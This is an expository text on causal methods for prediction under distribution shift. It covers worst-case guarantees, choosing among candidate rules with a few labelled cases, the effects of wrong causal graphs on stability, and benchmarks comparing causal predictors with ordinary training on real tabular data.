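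Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study linear models with hidden common causes. They define the worst-case error as the largest error over all allowed shifts and all models that fit the training data. They find that the ranking of robust methods changes drastically between cases where the data determine the worst-case error and cases where they don't, so the best method in the first case may be a poor choice in the second. Their proof that their own estimator is optimal covers only the linear setting.

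Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, also extend worst-case guarantees to questions that the data leave partly open. When all the variables are discrete, the causal models that fit a given graph can be written in a standard form, so one can search for the model in which a prediction rule does worst. Kostin and colleagues point out that no such form is known for real-valued variables.

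Narrower bounds are more useful. If the modeller in the example could not rule out that the drug lowers the score, β could be anything below 1, and no finite guarantee would be possible.

### Sorting a list of candidates with a few labelled cases

One can keep a list of candidate rules and use data from the deployment environment to choose among them, instead of seeking a guarantee that covers everything the graph leaves undecided. Kostin and colleagues work out how many labelled cases this takes in linear regression.

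The list contains the largest stable feature sets for every combination of a graph and a set of shifts that the modeller's knowledge leaves possible. For the single town in the lung-damage example, these are the three sets from the table of graphs. If the modeller knows nothing about the shifts, any feature that causes the target in every possible graph belongs to every set on the list. If the modeller knows nothing about the graph either, the list contains every subset of the features. Each set on the list yields one candidate rule, fitted to the plentiful training data.

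The obvious next step is to keep the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled deployment cases. Kostin and colleagues show that this wastes data and can end up worse than ignoring the old data altogether. Their procedure has two stages, each with half of the labelled cases:

1. Fit an ordinary regression to the first half alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from this regression's to be explained by sampling error. If none are left, return the regression.
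2. On the second half, compute a weighted combination of the remaining candidates that favours the accurate ones. Discard candidates whose predictions are too far from those of the combination, and repeat until the list stops shrinking.

The first stage ensures that, up to a constant factor, the result is never worse than what could be achieved with the labelled cases alone. The second stage combines candidates because a combination comes close to the best candidate faster than any method that selects only one.

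The theorem depends on margins. A candidate's margin Δ is the difference between its error in the deployment environment and that of the best candidate. Let k be the number of candidates and n the number of labelled cases. If the best candidate is close to the best possible linear rule and there is enough training data, the procedure matches that candidate whenever every other margin is at least of the order of

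log(k) / n

Because of the logarithm, the number of labelled cases needed grows slowly with the length of the list. With margins of 0.1 and ignoring constants, the 1,024 subsets of ten features need about 70 labelled cases, and the million or so subsets of 20 features need about 140. Only candidates that survive the first stage count towards k, so a list full of bad rules needs few extra cases.

The theorem also requires a minimum number of labelled cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of features but doesn't depend on how accurate the final rule has to be. A fresh regression with ten features needs about 1,000 labelled cases to come within 0.01 of the best possible error. The procedure can reach the same accuracy with far fewer if the list includes a good candidate and the margins are wide.

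### Why no method can do much better

The condition on the margins is close to necessary. For two candidates and unlimited training data, Kostin and colleagues prove that if n is below a constant divided by Δ, any method has cases where its excess error is at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink to zero. In such cases, a method that must choose one of the two candidates can do no better than the worse one.

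A rough calculation shows where 1/Δ comes from. If one rule is nearly perfect and another's error is higher by Δ, their predictions typically differ by about √Δ. The noise in an average over n cases is about 1/√n, so the difference exceeds the noise only when n is larger than about 1/Δ.

The proof covers two candidates, and it is not known whether the log(k) in the condition is necessary for longer lists. Separately, Kostin and colleagues show that better causal knowledge does not always shorten the list. In some cases, a modeller who knows the whole graph, and knows that only one mechanism shifts, must still keep more than half of all the subsets to be sure the list includes the best one for any possible deployment environment.

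### Small, medium and large shifts

Kostin and colleagues illustrate the theory with a linear version of their skin cancer example. Both causes and one of the two symptoms shift by t between the training and deployment environments. For any t, the mean squared error is 1 for the rule based on the causes and 0.5 for the rule based on the causes and the unshifted symptom. The rule based on all the features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, so it is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.2.

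If the training data come from two environments that differ in only one of the causes, tests across these environments accept all eight sets that contain this cause. Invariant causal prediction returns only that cause, and the error of the resulting rule grows without limit as t grows, because the other cause shifts as well. The eight sets still include the best stable set, and a few labelled cases can be enough to identify it.

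The number of labelled cases needed depends on t. When the shift was small, the procedure correctly picked the rule with all the features. When it was large, the unstable rules made such big errors that four labelled cases were enough to reject them, even when the procedure started from all 16 subsets. With medium shifts and four labelled cases, the procedure did worse than the best stable rule, and the gap grew with the length of the list. With eight cases the gap was much smaller.

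Kostin and colleagues prove the general version for linear models without hidden common causes. When a shift adds some amount to the variables, the errors of the unstable candidates grow with t², apart from rare coincidences, while those of the stable candidates stay the same. A large shift therefore does not help to find the best stable candidate. If the second symptom is only mildly informative, the modeller may need many labelled cases to learn that it is worth including.

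### Tests on a light tunnel and on genes

The first test on real data used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source, polarising filters and sensors. Its designers know how the parts affect one another, and researchers can change them one at a time. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from other variables. The training data came from three environments with 10,000 records each. The candidates were all the feature sets that passed the invariance test. The deployment environment had a strong shift that did not occur in training.

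Averaged over 50 runs, ordinary training on the pooled data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The procedure had a low error with few labelled cases, and with more it beat simply choosing the best-scoring candidate.

In a second test on the tunnel, a pretrained image model converted photographs of the light into lists of numbers, which served as the inputs. There were no feature sets to choose from, so Kostin and colleagues trained 21 candidate rules on different combinations of environments, using three training methods, two of which aim for robustness. When trained on all the data, all three methods had large errors in the new environment, and their rules were very similar because the training environments did not differ enough. Given labelled cases, the procedure did about as well as the best candidate or a fresh model, whichever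 was better. Picking the best-scoring candidate did worse than the fresh model.

The theorem does not strictly cover these results because it requires the thresholds for discarding candidates to be large enough. Kostin and colleagues set them by a rule of thumb that worked best in practice but may not meet that requirement.

Very little may be known about the graph at the start, as the gene data show. Kostin and colleagues took ten genes from experiments on human cells and tried to predict the activity of one from the other nine. The invariance test rejected every feature set, even on subsets of the environments, probably because many unrecorded genes affect the recorded ones and some of the relationships are not linear. All 512 subsets therefore remained candidates, and the choice among them depended entirely on the labelled cases, of which there were between 5 and 60.

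## What goes wrong when the graph or the list of changes is wrong?

The proofs for surgery, feature selection and the procedures that learn part of the graph all assume that the graph or the equivalence class is correct. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) warn that adding or reversing a single arrow can change which distributions are stable.

### Four mistakes on one graph

In the lung-damage example, the health service uses years of dusty work (W) and the breathing test (M) to predict lung damage (Y). It leaves out sick leave (L), which depends on local rules. The best rule for these two features is their average, (W + M)/2, with an error of 0.50. Suppose the service has made one of four mistakes:

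- **A missing arrow.** People who take more sick leave lose fitness, and each extra unit of leave worsens the breathing test by half a unit. Nobody drew the arrow L → M.
- **A reversed arrow.** Dust is harmless, and people with damaged lungs stay in dusty jobs because nobody else will hire them.
- **An unnoticed common cause.** Poverty pushes people into dusty jobs and also harms their lungs in other ways, which accounts for half of the association between W and Y.
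- **An unmarked shift.** Clinics in the new town use machines that read 2 units higher.

Each mistake leaves open a path that the service thinks it has closed.

| Mistake | Open path | Change in the new town | Error of (W + M)/2 there | Lowest error of a stable rule with the correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | S₂ → L → M ← Y | rules add 4 units to L | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Reversed arrow | S₁ → W ← Y | W is 2 units higher | 1.50 | 0.67 |
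| Unnoticed common cause | S₁ → W ↔ Y | W is 2 units higher | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Unmarked shift | S₃ → M ← Y | M reads 2 units higher | 1.50 | 1.00 |

W, M and Y have the same joint distribution in the training town in all four cases, so the validation error is always 0.50, as it would be if the graph were right. The service therefore gets no warning that the guarantee on its rule is false.

A wrong graph doesn't always lead to a worse prediction. With the unnoticed common cause, the unstable rule still has a lower error in this town than the best stable one, though its error rises to 6.75 if W is 10 units higher.

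Some mistakes in the graph leave the rule stable. If dust also irritated the airways on the day of the test, the graph would lack an arrow W → M, but the rule would still be stable because the model already conditions on W. Extra arrows are also safe, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. A graph with an extra arrow still describes the process correctly, and any guarantee based on it still holds. But the extra arrow may lead the modeller to discard a useful feature, which would make the predictions less accurate.

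*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found a similar asymmetry on a different task, scoring how much each feature contributes to an outcome. The experimenters corrupted 25%, 50% or 75% of a graph's arrows. Removing or reversing arrows made the scores much worse, while adding false ones barely mattered.

### A missing arrow in the aspirin graph

The aspirin example assumed that smoking affects chest pain only through cancer and aspirin. Suppose instead that smoking also raises the probability of pain by 0.2 for every combination of cancer and aspirin use, and the modeller leaves this arrow out. Surgery still returns P(T) · P(C | T, A). But P(C | T, A) now depends on the proportion of smokers in each group, and so on the prescribing policy, because conditioning on A opens the path S → A ← K → C.

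| Among aspirin takers | Training hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers among those with cancer | 94% | 50% |
| Smokers among those without cancer | 77% | 17% |
| Pain among those with cancer | 59% | 50% |
| Pain among those without cancer | 25% | 13% |
| Surgery rule fitted here, for a patient with pain | 25% | 35% |
| Correct probability here, for a patient with pain | 32% | 24% |

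A stable rule would give the same figure wherever the modeller fitted it. The interventional distribution that surgery is meant to estimate gives 29% at both hospitals, but nobody can calculate it without records of smoking. With the correct graph, the algorithm would have found that smoking links cancer, aspirin and pain in a single group. It would then have rejected every rule that uses pain and returned only P(T), which is 12.5% for everyone.

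By luck, the rule from the training hospital works well at the second one. Its 25% is close to the correct 24% because fewer aspirin takers have cancer there but pain is a stronger sign of it, and these two changes nearly cancel out. Over all four combinations of aspirin and pain, the typical gap between the rule and the correct probability is 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for ordinary training and 14 for P(T). The modeller could not have known in advance that the rule would work this well. At a hospital that gives aspirin only to non-smokers, the correct figure for the same patient is 17%, so the rule's 25% would be too high.

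### What the records can reveal

If a graph implies that two variables are independent given some others, the modeller can test this on the training data. A clear dependence shows that the graph is wrong. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a causal-graph program, explains that the program lists these implications and omits any that involve unobserved variables. Graphs with fewer arrows usually imply more independences, so they are easier to refute.

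The aspirin graph has no implications that can be tested with the recorded variables, because an arrow or a bidirected edge joins every pair of them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, makes the same point about graphs without hidden causes in which every pair is connected. The aspirin graph also implies that smoking and pain are independent given cancer and aspirin, but testing this requires a sample of patients who have been asked whether they smoke. Among cancer patients on aspirin, 60% of the smokers and 40% of the non-smokers would report pain, so a modest survey would reveal the missing arrow.

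A second hospital's records can reveal it too, if they include diagnoses. The selection diagram implies that patients with the same cancer status and aspirin use report pain equally often at both hospitals. But in the example, 25% of aspirin takers without cancer have pain at one hospital and 13% at the other. With about 170 such patients from each hospital, a standard test would detect the difference four times out of five. If the two hospitals prescribed the same way, there would be no difference to detect.

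For graphs without hidden causes, the number of independence tests needed grows in proportion to the number of variables. Hidden causes make the list of independences much longer and harder to compile. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) provides an algorithm that finds each successive independence to test in polynomial time, whereas a naive search can take exponential time to find even one.

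*Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) studies the effect of frequently merging and testing code changes on software quality. The researchers drew a graph from the literature, tested its implied independences on their dataset, and built a new graph from the literature and the data. Such a graph needs another test on fresh data, because it has already been adjusted to fit the first dataset.

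With many variables, some tests will fail by chance or because of small inaccuracies, so the modeller needs a way to judge how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) compares the graph with versions of itself whose variable names have been randomly shuffled. It also counts how many of these random graphs imply the same independences as the original. If many do, passing the tests is weak evidence that the original is right.

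A graph learned from a dataset tends to pass independence tests on the same dataset. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) shows this in simulations with 200 learned graphs at each of six sample sizes. A permutation test rated most of them better than random, including many with errors, probably because the learning algorithm had already fitted them to the independences in the data. The paper's own tests, which use extreme events, rejected graphs more often the further they were from the true graph.

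### What they cannot settle

Independence tests often can't determine the direction of an arrow. Of the four mistakes in the lung-damage example, tests on the training town's records would reveal only the missing arrow, by showing that sick leave and the breathing test are dependent among people with equal lung damage.

Stronger assumptions can sometimes determine which way an arrow points. In its simulations, *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, which can orient arrows if the mechanisms are linear and the noise is not normally distributed. But this replaces an assumption about the graph with one about the mechanisms, and the new assumption may be no easier to defend.

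No dataset can show a shift that has not happened yet. Butler and colleagues give examples from medicine that would have been hard to list in advance. The definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, which changed who counted as a case. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A sepsis model built to survive changes in test-ordering policy and equipment would have had no protection against the new definition, which changes the target itself.

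An analyst may detect a shift without knowing its cause. Butler and colleagues note that P(target | features) can change because a mechanism changed, a hidden common cause shifted, or different patients entered the records. Each cause needs a different marker in the graph. Given enough environments, the STRUBI algorithm of Nanavati and colleagues can help distinguish them.

### Where graphs come from

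Most of the graphs in this literature come from the researchers' own knowledge of the field. Subbaswamy and colleagues (2019) say that building a selection diagram generally requires such knowledge, and they drew their bike-rental graph from it. Experts are better at some questions than others. Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, observe that few people would dispute that smoking causes cancer, but calling it a direct cause is wrong once the graph includes the biological steps in between. Knowing the order of events also helps, because a later measurement cannot affect an earlier one.

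Researchers usually score algorithms that learn the graph from data by structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph. Another measure, structural intervention distance, compares what the two graphs imply about interventions. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) uses both. When an algorithm returns an equivalence class, the paper follows a common practice of assuming that every undecided arrow points the right way, so the scores overstate the quality of the graph a modeller would actually have.

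Structural Hamming distance also counts every mistake equally. In the lung-damage example, omitting L → M and omitting W → M each add 1 to the distance, but only the first breaks the guarantee.

Language models are a newer source of arrows, which they can propose from the names and descriptions of the variables. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on six published graphs. They asked whether the first variable in each ordered pair directly causes the second, for a total of about 2.5 million questions.

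The models proposed far too many arrows. They wrongly accepted 40% of pairs in which the first variable affects the second only indirectly and 36% of pairs in which the true arrow runs the other way, compared with 28% of the other unconnected pairs. In more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed pairs, the models gave a confidence of at least 80%.

Extra arrows are the safe mistake, but the models also missed many real ones. On Hepar2, a medical graph, only 9% of the arrows that the larger models proposed were in the published graph, and they found only 59% of the published arrows. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, the figures were 2% and 48%. The models did much better on a graph with seven variables (61% and 83%), but Kumar and colleagues found signs that some of them had learned that graph in training. The test did not include the strongest proprietary models, which may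 do better.

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) separates two questions that Kumar and colleagues combine, whether a link exists and which direction it runs. On its benchmark graphs, a language model was right about direction 93% of the time but about existence only 66% of the time. On one graph, its accuracy on existence was 44%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests using independence tests on data to find which variables are directly linked, and a language model or an expert to suggest the directions that the tests leave open. The modeller would still have to check each suggestion, since a single reversed arrow can be enough to make a rule unstable.

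### How quickly do predictions get worse?

The closest measurements test predictions of the distribution that results when somebody sets a variable from outside, which is the kind of distribution surgery also relies on. Reuter and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated datasets to make such predictions, and gave it a table showing which variables cause which others, directly or indirectly. As they hid more of the entries, accuracy fell steadily until the network did about as well as one that never had the table. This experiment measures the effect of not knowing part of the graph, which may differ from the effect of getting it wrong.

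They also compared their network with CausalPFN, which always assumes that the recorded features are enough to correct for every common cause. On 30,000 simulated datasets, CausalPFN was only slightly less accurate than their network when this assumption was true, but much less accurate when it was false. In another test, information about the graph noticeably reduced the squared error only in the fifth of datasets where the consequences of observing a variable and setting it differed most. Surgery is meant for those cases, so an error in the graph probably matters more to surgery than an average over all datasets would suggest.

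The damage depends on how a method uses the graph. *Marginal integration for nonparametric causal inference* (2014) randomly removed and added arrows in graphs with 50 variables and compared methods for estimating causal effects. Methods that follow each causal path step by step were much more sensitive to wrong arrows than methods that only use the graph to choose which variables to adjust for, because one missing arrow can break a path. Graph surgery may also be more sensitive when the ID algorithm builds its formula from several terms, because the result then depends on many parts of the graph. The 2014 experiments did not include surgery.

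*CAFE* (2026) is one of two other studies that found more tolerance for errors. Its system builds new features automatically, using a learned graph as a hint about which features to combine. Accuracy declined smoothly as the graph got worse, and the system still beat random grouping with more than eight wrong arrows. This worked because the system could depart from the graph when validation performance favoured doing so. A modeller who wants stability can't allow that. In the lung-damage example, including sick leave improves validation performance, and the graph is the only reason to leave it out.

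*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) used a graph of how images arise to estimate which factors hurt an image classifier. The estimates were still useful when the assumed graph differed from the true one by many arrows. The paper also suggests repeating the analysis with several candidate graphs to see whether the conclusions change. A modeller can do the same with graph surgery and drop any rule that only one doubtful graph supports.

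### Do methods without a graph avoid the problem?

Subbaswamy and colleagues replied in 2022 that learning from datasets also requires assumptions, which are harder to see. They direct the argument at invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model to turn its inputs into features for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. IRM needs no graph and can work on raw data such as images.

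One objection to invariant risk minimization (IRM) is that it doesn't identify how the training environments differ, so a developer can't say which shifts the trained model withstands or choose a particular change to protect against. In a selection diagram, the markers list the changes, and a buyer can read them.

*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) supports part of this. It proposes a method that learns from several environments without a graph. The method's guarantee covers only the types and directions of shift that occur among those environments. Within those limits, it can handle shifts in hidden variables and in the target, as anchor regression can.

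The reply is a good argument for writing assumptions down, because an expert can point to a missing arrow in a drawn graph and a set of learned features offers nothing comparable to object to. But it does not answer the complaint that the graph may be wrong. In the aspirin example, the modeller correctly marked the prescribing policy as the mechanism that would change, and nothing else changed, yet the rule was unstable because of an arrow elsewhere in the graph. A buyer who reads only the markers would miss this, because the promise of stability also depends on every arrow that the modeller left out.

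Comparing datasets from several hospitals could have exposed this error, because pain rates among similar patients would have differed between hospitals. Such a comparison would not reveal the effect of new breathing-test machines that no training town has used, but a modeller who knows that towns buy different machines could mark that shift in advance. The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so it is worth testing a drawn graph on several datasets whenever they exist.

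Subbaswamy and colleagues also suggest a check for models trained without a graph. The developer detects which mechanisms differ between the training environments, reweights the test data to imitate a further change in one of them, and sees whether the predicted probabilities still match the observed frequencies. For IRM, this would produce something like a list of covered shifts. However, calculating the weights requires records of the mechanism's causes. In the aspirin example, the cause is smoking, which nobody recorded, so a developer who calculated the weights without it could get a reassuring result from a test that doesn't imitate the intended change.

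## Do stable predictors beat ordinary training on real tables of data?

Most of the experiments so far used simulated shifts or real records altered to create a shift. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran a much larger test on unaltered records. They compared models that use only the causes of the target with models that use every recorded feature. In all 16 prediction tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate in both the training environment and a new one.

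### Sixteen tasks and three lists of features

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction problems from health care, finance, education, public policy and civic life (Gardner and Popović, 2023, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*). Each task splits its records into a training environment and a new one. Six examples show how much the splits and the feature lists vary.

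| Task | Training environment | New environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | rest of the United States | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voted for president | other regions | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Diabetes | white people | people of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | underweight or normal weight | overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
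| Unemployment | high-school diploma or more | no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by reading the research on each topic, and they consulted a doctor about the intensive-care data. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. For diabetes, these features were sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. The arguably causal list adds features that probably affect the target but may also respond to it, such as obesity, which raises the risk of diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. Five tasks also had anticausal features, which the target affects, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes.

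Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each list, including ensembles of decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to resist shifts. They gave each method 50 tuning attempts and kept the version most accurate on held-back records from the training environment. The main results come from about 42,000 models, and the checks from about 468,000 more.

### The results

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features had the highest accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly) in both environments, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features beat those that used the shorter list of causal features just as consistently. In seven tasks, the models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

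A model could be less accurate everywhere and still lose less accuracy when it moves to new data, but the causal features didn't provide this benefit either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly further with the causal features than with all the features. It fell less only in predicting death in hospital, where the causal model predicted that every patient would survive.

Models that used only the anticausal features did no better than always guessing the more common answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

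Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that look for stable relationships across datasets, such as invariant risk minimisation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments to run them. None did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

### Were the shifts too mild?

One explanation is that the environments did not differ enough for stability to pay. Simulations by Nastl and Hardt agree with the theory that the causes alone predict best only after a strong shift. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, make the same point in a reply to them, with an example in which the target is

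Y = aX + s · bR + noise

Here X is the feature they call causal, R stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1 in the new environment, the model with all the features wins. When s becomes −1, the model that uses X alone wins. If X and R are unrelated, the noise has variance 1 and bR has variance B, the errors are 1 + (1 − s)²B with all the features and 1 + s²B with X alone. The causal model therefore wins only if the link loses more than half its strength. (Read as a causal graph, the equation makes R a cause as well, so the example is about a changing link more than about causes and non-causes.)

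The real tasks are harder to judge because accuracy is a poor measure of how much the relationships changed. In the four tasks that Nastl and Hardt plot in their main text, accuracy fell by only about 1 to 8 percentage points between environments. For diabetes, every rule they plot scored about 87% to 88% in the training environment and about 82% to 84% in the new one, including the rule that always predicts no diabetes. Most of that drop reflects how much more common the disease is in the second group. Gardner and Popović similarly found a strong relationship across their tasks between the loss of accuracy and the change in how common the target is.

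Accuracy can also miss the errors that stable methods are meant to prevent. In the aspirin example, the ordinary rule gave a patient with aspirin and chest pain a 45% probability of cancer at a hospital where the correct figure was 26%. Both figures are below 50%, so both lead to the prediction "no cancer". The ordinary rule, the surgery rule and the correct probabilities give that prediction for every patient, so all three have an accuracy of 87.5% at both hospitals. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight. Balanced accuracy would not distinguish the three aspirin rules either, because each would score 50%.

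Nastl and Hardt offer a theoretical reason for using every feature. They argue that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the same rule makes the fewest errors in all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but the best rule can change when the weights also depend on the target, as they do when a disease becomes more common.

### Was the sorting too rough?

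In theory, a predictor that uses the full set of direct causes is stable, but neither list is that set. The causal list leaves out obesity for diabetes, and education and occupation for income, because the target may also influence them. The arguably causal list probably includes some effects of the target. Nastl and Hardt call both lists approximations and say they likely made some mistakes.

They checked whether such mistakes could explain the result. With one exception, removing any one feature from the causal list, or adding any one to the arguably causal list, did not produce a model that beat the one using all the features. They also tested 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, and with the same exception, none did significantly better than the full set. These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the result. They are weaker evidence that no subset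 could beat the full set, because the income task alone has about 8 million subsets, and a random one usually drops useful features along with any harmful ones.

The exception was a task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, made predictions more accurate at new schools. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the whole study, so a rule to keep the causes would have kept it. The mix of skills differed a lot between the training schools and the new ones, so a model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are. A causal graph does not solve this extrapolation problem.

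Machlanski and colleagues question the sorting for a different reason. They looked at the three tasks where using all the features had the largest advantage, and used Nastl and Hardt's published measurements of how much each feature's relationship with the target changed. Many of the features whose relationships changed most were on the causal lists, such as race and place of birth for income, while the relationships of many features not on those lists hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features or that there were hidden common causes.

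The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because each feature was measured separately. The relationship between income and place of birth can differ in New England because people there have different jobs and schooling, even if every mechanism is the same. Only the full set of causes has to predict the target the same way everywhere. The second part is more useful, since features that hardly changed would help a model in both environments whether or not they were causes.

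### Did the target's own mechanism change?

If the way the target arises differs between environments, no feature set is stable, and a model that uses only the target's causes can fail like any other. Several of the splits make such a difference likely. The blood-pressure task trains on people of normal weight or less and tests on people who are overweight or obese. Weight itself affects blood pressure, so in a selection diagram the marker for this split would point directly at the target. The unemployment task splits people by education, which affects their chances of finding a job.

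Nastl and Hardt also note that social scientists do not expect causal relationships to hold everywhere. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

Their results for invariant causal prediction, which they could run on six tasks, provide some direct evidence. The method rejected every feature set in four of the tasks (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), probably because the target's mechanism varied or important causes were missing from the records. However, the samples were large, with about 121,000 records for income, so the tests could also have rejected sets because of differences too small to matter, or because the method's model did not fit the data.

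A change in the target's mechanism would also help explain why the target's effects were useful. In the earlier example, where dust masks halve the damage per year of work, the model that uses only years of dusty work has an error of 2.25 in the new town. Adding the breathing test reduces the error to 0.81.

### Are the recorded causes too weak?

The features on the causal lists often provide little information about the individual case. For death in hospital, the causal list contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, while the full table has 7,491 columns, including the patient's vital signs. A model with only those five features unsurprisingly predicts that everyone will survive.

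Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often beats stable predictors on realistic benchmarks. Stable feature sets can predict weakly, and the available datasets usually do not determine which feature set is stable, so a method may fail to find it.

As Zuo and Wang argue, features that are not causes can also stand in for unrecorded causes. Nastl and Hardt removed such features one at a time. For income, accuracy in the new region fell significantly when they removed marital status, health insurance through an employer, or relationship to the head of the household. None of these is an obvious cause of income, but all carry information about a person's economic circumstances. For sepsis, the hospital mattered, probably because hospitals serve patients with different risks.

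This explanation has the most direct support of the four, because the causal models also predicted poorly in the training environment, where there was no shift. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore partly due to how weakly the recorded causes predict the target, and it would probably have been much the same if the new environments had been identical to the old ones.

### Two different pieces of advice

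Using only the causes is different from using the best feature set that is stable under the shifts you expect. In the lung-damage example, only the second approach allows the model to use the breathing test.

Nastl and Hardt found strong evidence against the first recommendation. They did not test the second, because nobody had specified in advance which mechanisms would change in any of the 16 tasks, and the stable sets cannot be identified without that information. Under the second recommendation, one would expect gains from adding anticausal features if their mechanisms stayed much the same, but the study did not check whether they had. Methods that search for stable relationships across datasets come closer to the second recommendation, and their failure in the eight tasks does count against them. However, the new environments may have changed in ways that the training environments did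 not show.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the second recommendation. They predicted the activity of one gene from ten others after an experimenter had altered one of the ten, so they knew which mechanism had changed. In 39 problems the altered gene was a cause of the target, and the other methods improved little on using all ten genes. In the remaining problems it was not a cause, and a model based on a stable subset made less severe errors than one fitted to all ten genes in the pooled data. But they had chosen cases in which the altered gene was strongly correlated with the target, where ordinary training is most vulnerable. Ignoring every gene and predicting the average also did comparatively well in these cases.

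The tests of surgery with declared shifts are also limited. The researchers created the harmful shifts in the intensive-care and sepsis experiments, and surgery had no advantage on average in the bike-rental data, where the shifts were natural.

### What a fair test would need

Nastl and Hardt say that the burden of proof is on the people who propose causal methods to find real datasets where they work. A test that could meet it would have these parts:

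1. **A shift that somebody names in advance.** The organisers state which step will change, such as the test-ordering policy or the equipment, and choose places or periods where it did. Otherwise the modeller has no basis for placing the markers.
2. **A graph that the modeller draws and publishes before seeing any results from the new environments.** This prevents the modeller from moving an arrow after a disappointing score.
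3. **The right opponents.** These include ordinary training on all the features, ordinary training without the features whose mechanism is due to change, and the causes alone. Surgery should beat the second of these to justify the extra work.
4. **Many new environments, with both the average and the largest error.** A stable model may lose on the average and still be the better choice for somebody who has to avoid a disaster.
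5. **A score that depends on the predicted probabilities**, such as the Brier score, as well as accuracy.

The fourth part matters because the 16 tasks have only one new environment each, so they provide little evidence about rare, severe shifts. Ordinary training won all 16, but if the tasks were a random sample of the places where people use such models, it could lose in 17% of those places and still win all 16 about one time in 20.

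Nastl and Hardt describe a case that could be the basis for such a test. Nestor and co-authors trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and applied them to later years. In 2008 a change of clinical information system altered how measurements were recorded, and the models trained on raw data became much less accurate. Models whose inputs grouped the different records of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this might count as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. The result may equally show the value of repairing the measurements, which doesn't require dropping features or deleting mechanisms.

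A researcher who already knows what happened in 2008 cannot draw the graph without being influenced by that knowledge. Hospitals usually plan a change of record system well ahead, so modellers could publish their graphs and fitted models before the next change and score them afterwards.

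## Can hand-drawn causal graphs make image and language models robust?

Feature selection and graph surgery act on named variables. A health service can drop sick leave from a model because sick leave has its own column in the table. A chest X-ray is a grid of pixels, and no pixel stands for "pneumonia" or "portable scanner". The scanner affects the whole image, so there is no column to drop or arrow to cut. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, give this as the reason methods that select stable features do not suit images.

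Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia, and half of its training images come from patients with the disease. Staff take a portable scanner to the beds of the sickest patients, so 90% of patients with pneumonia have a portable image, compared with 10% of the others. Portable images have a recognisable style. A shadow on the lungs appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, whichever scanner is used. The table gives the probability of pneumonia for each kind of image.

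| Image | Judging by the shadow alone | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| portable, shadow | 89% | 99% |
| portable, no shadow | 18% | 67% |
| fixed scanner, shadow | 89% | 47% |
| fixed scanner, no shadow | 18% | 2% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the ordinary model reports pneumonia in every portable image and in no other, so in effect it only recognises the scanner. Its accuracy at this hospital is 90%, compared with 85% for judging by the shadow. At a hospital that uses portable scanners equally often for patients with and without pneumonia, the ordinary model's accuracy falls to 50%, while judging by the shadow still gives 85%. Researchers call the scanner style a shortcut, an input feature that is easy to pick up and predicts the label in training, but whose link with the label may change.

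### Treating the whole image as one variable

The usual workaround is to draw a graph with only three variables: the label Y, the unwanted attribute A, and the raw input X.

Y → X ← A, Y ↔ A

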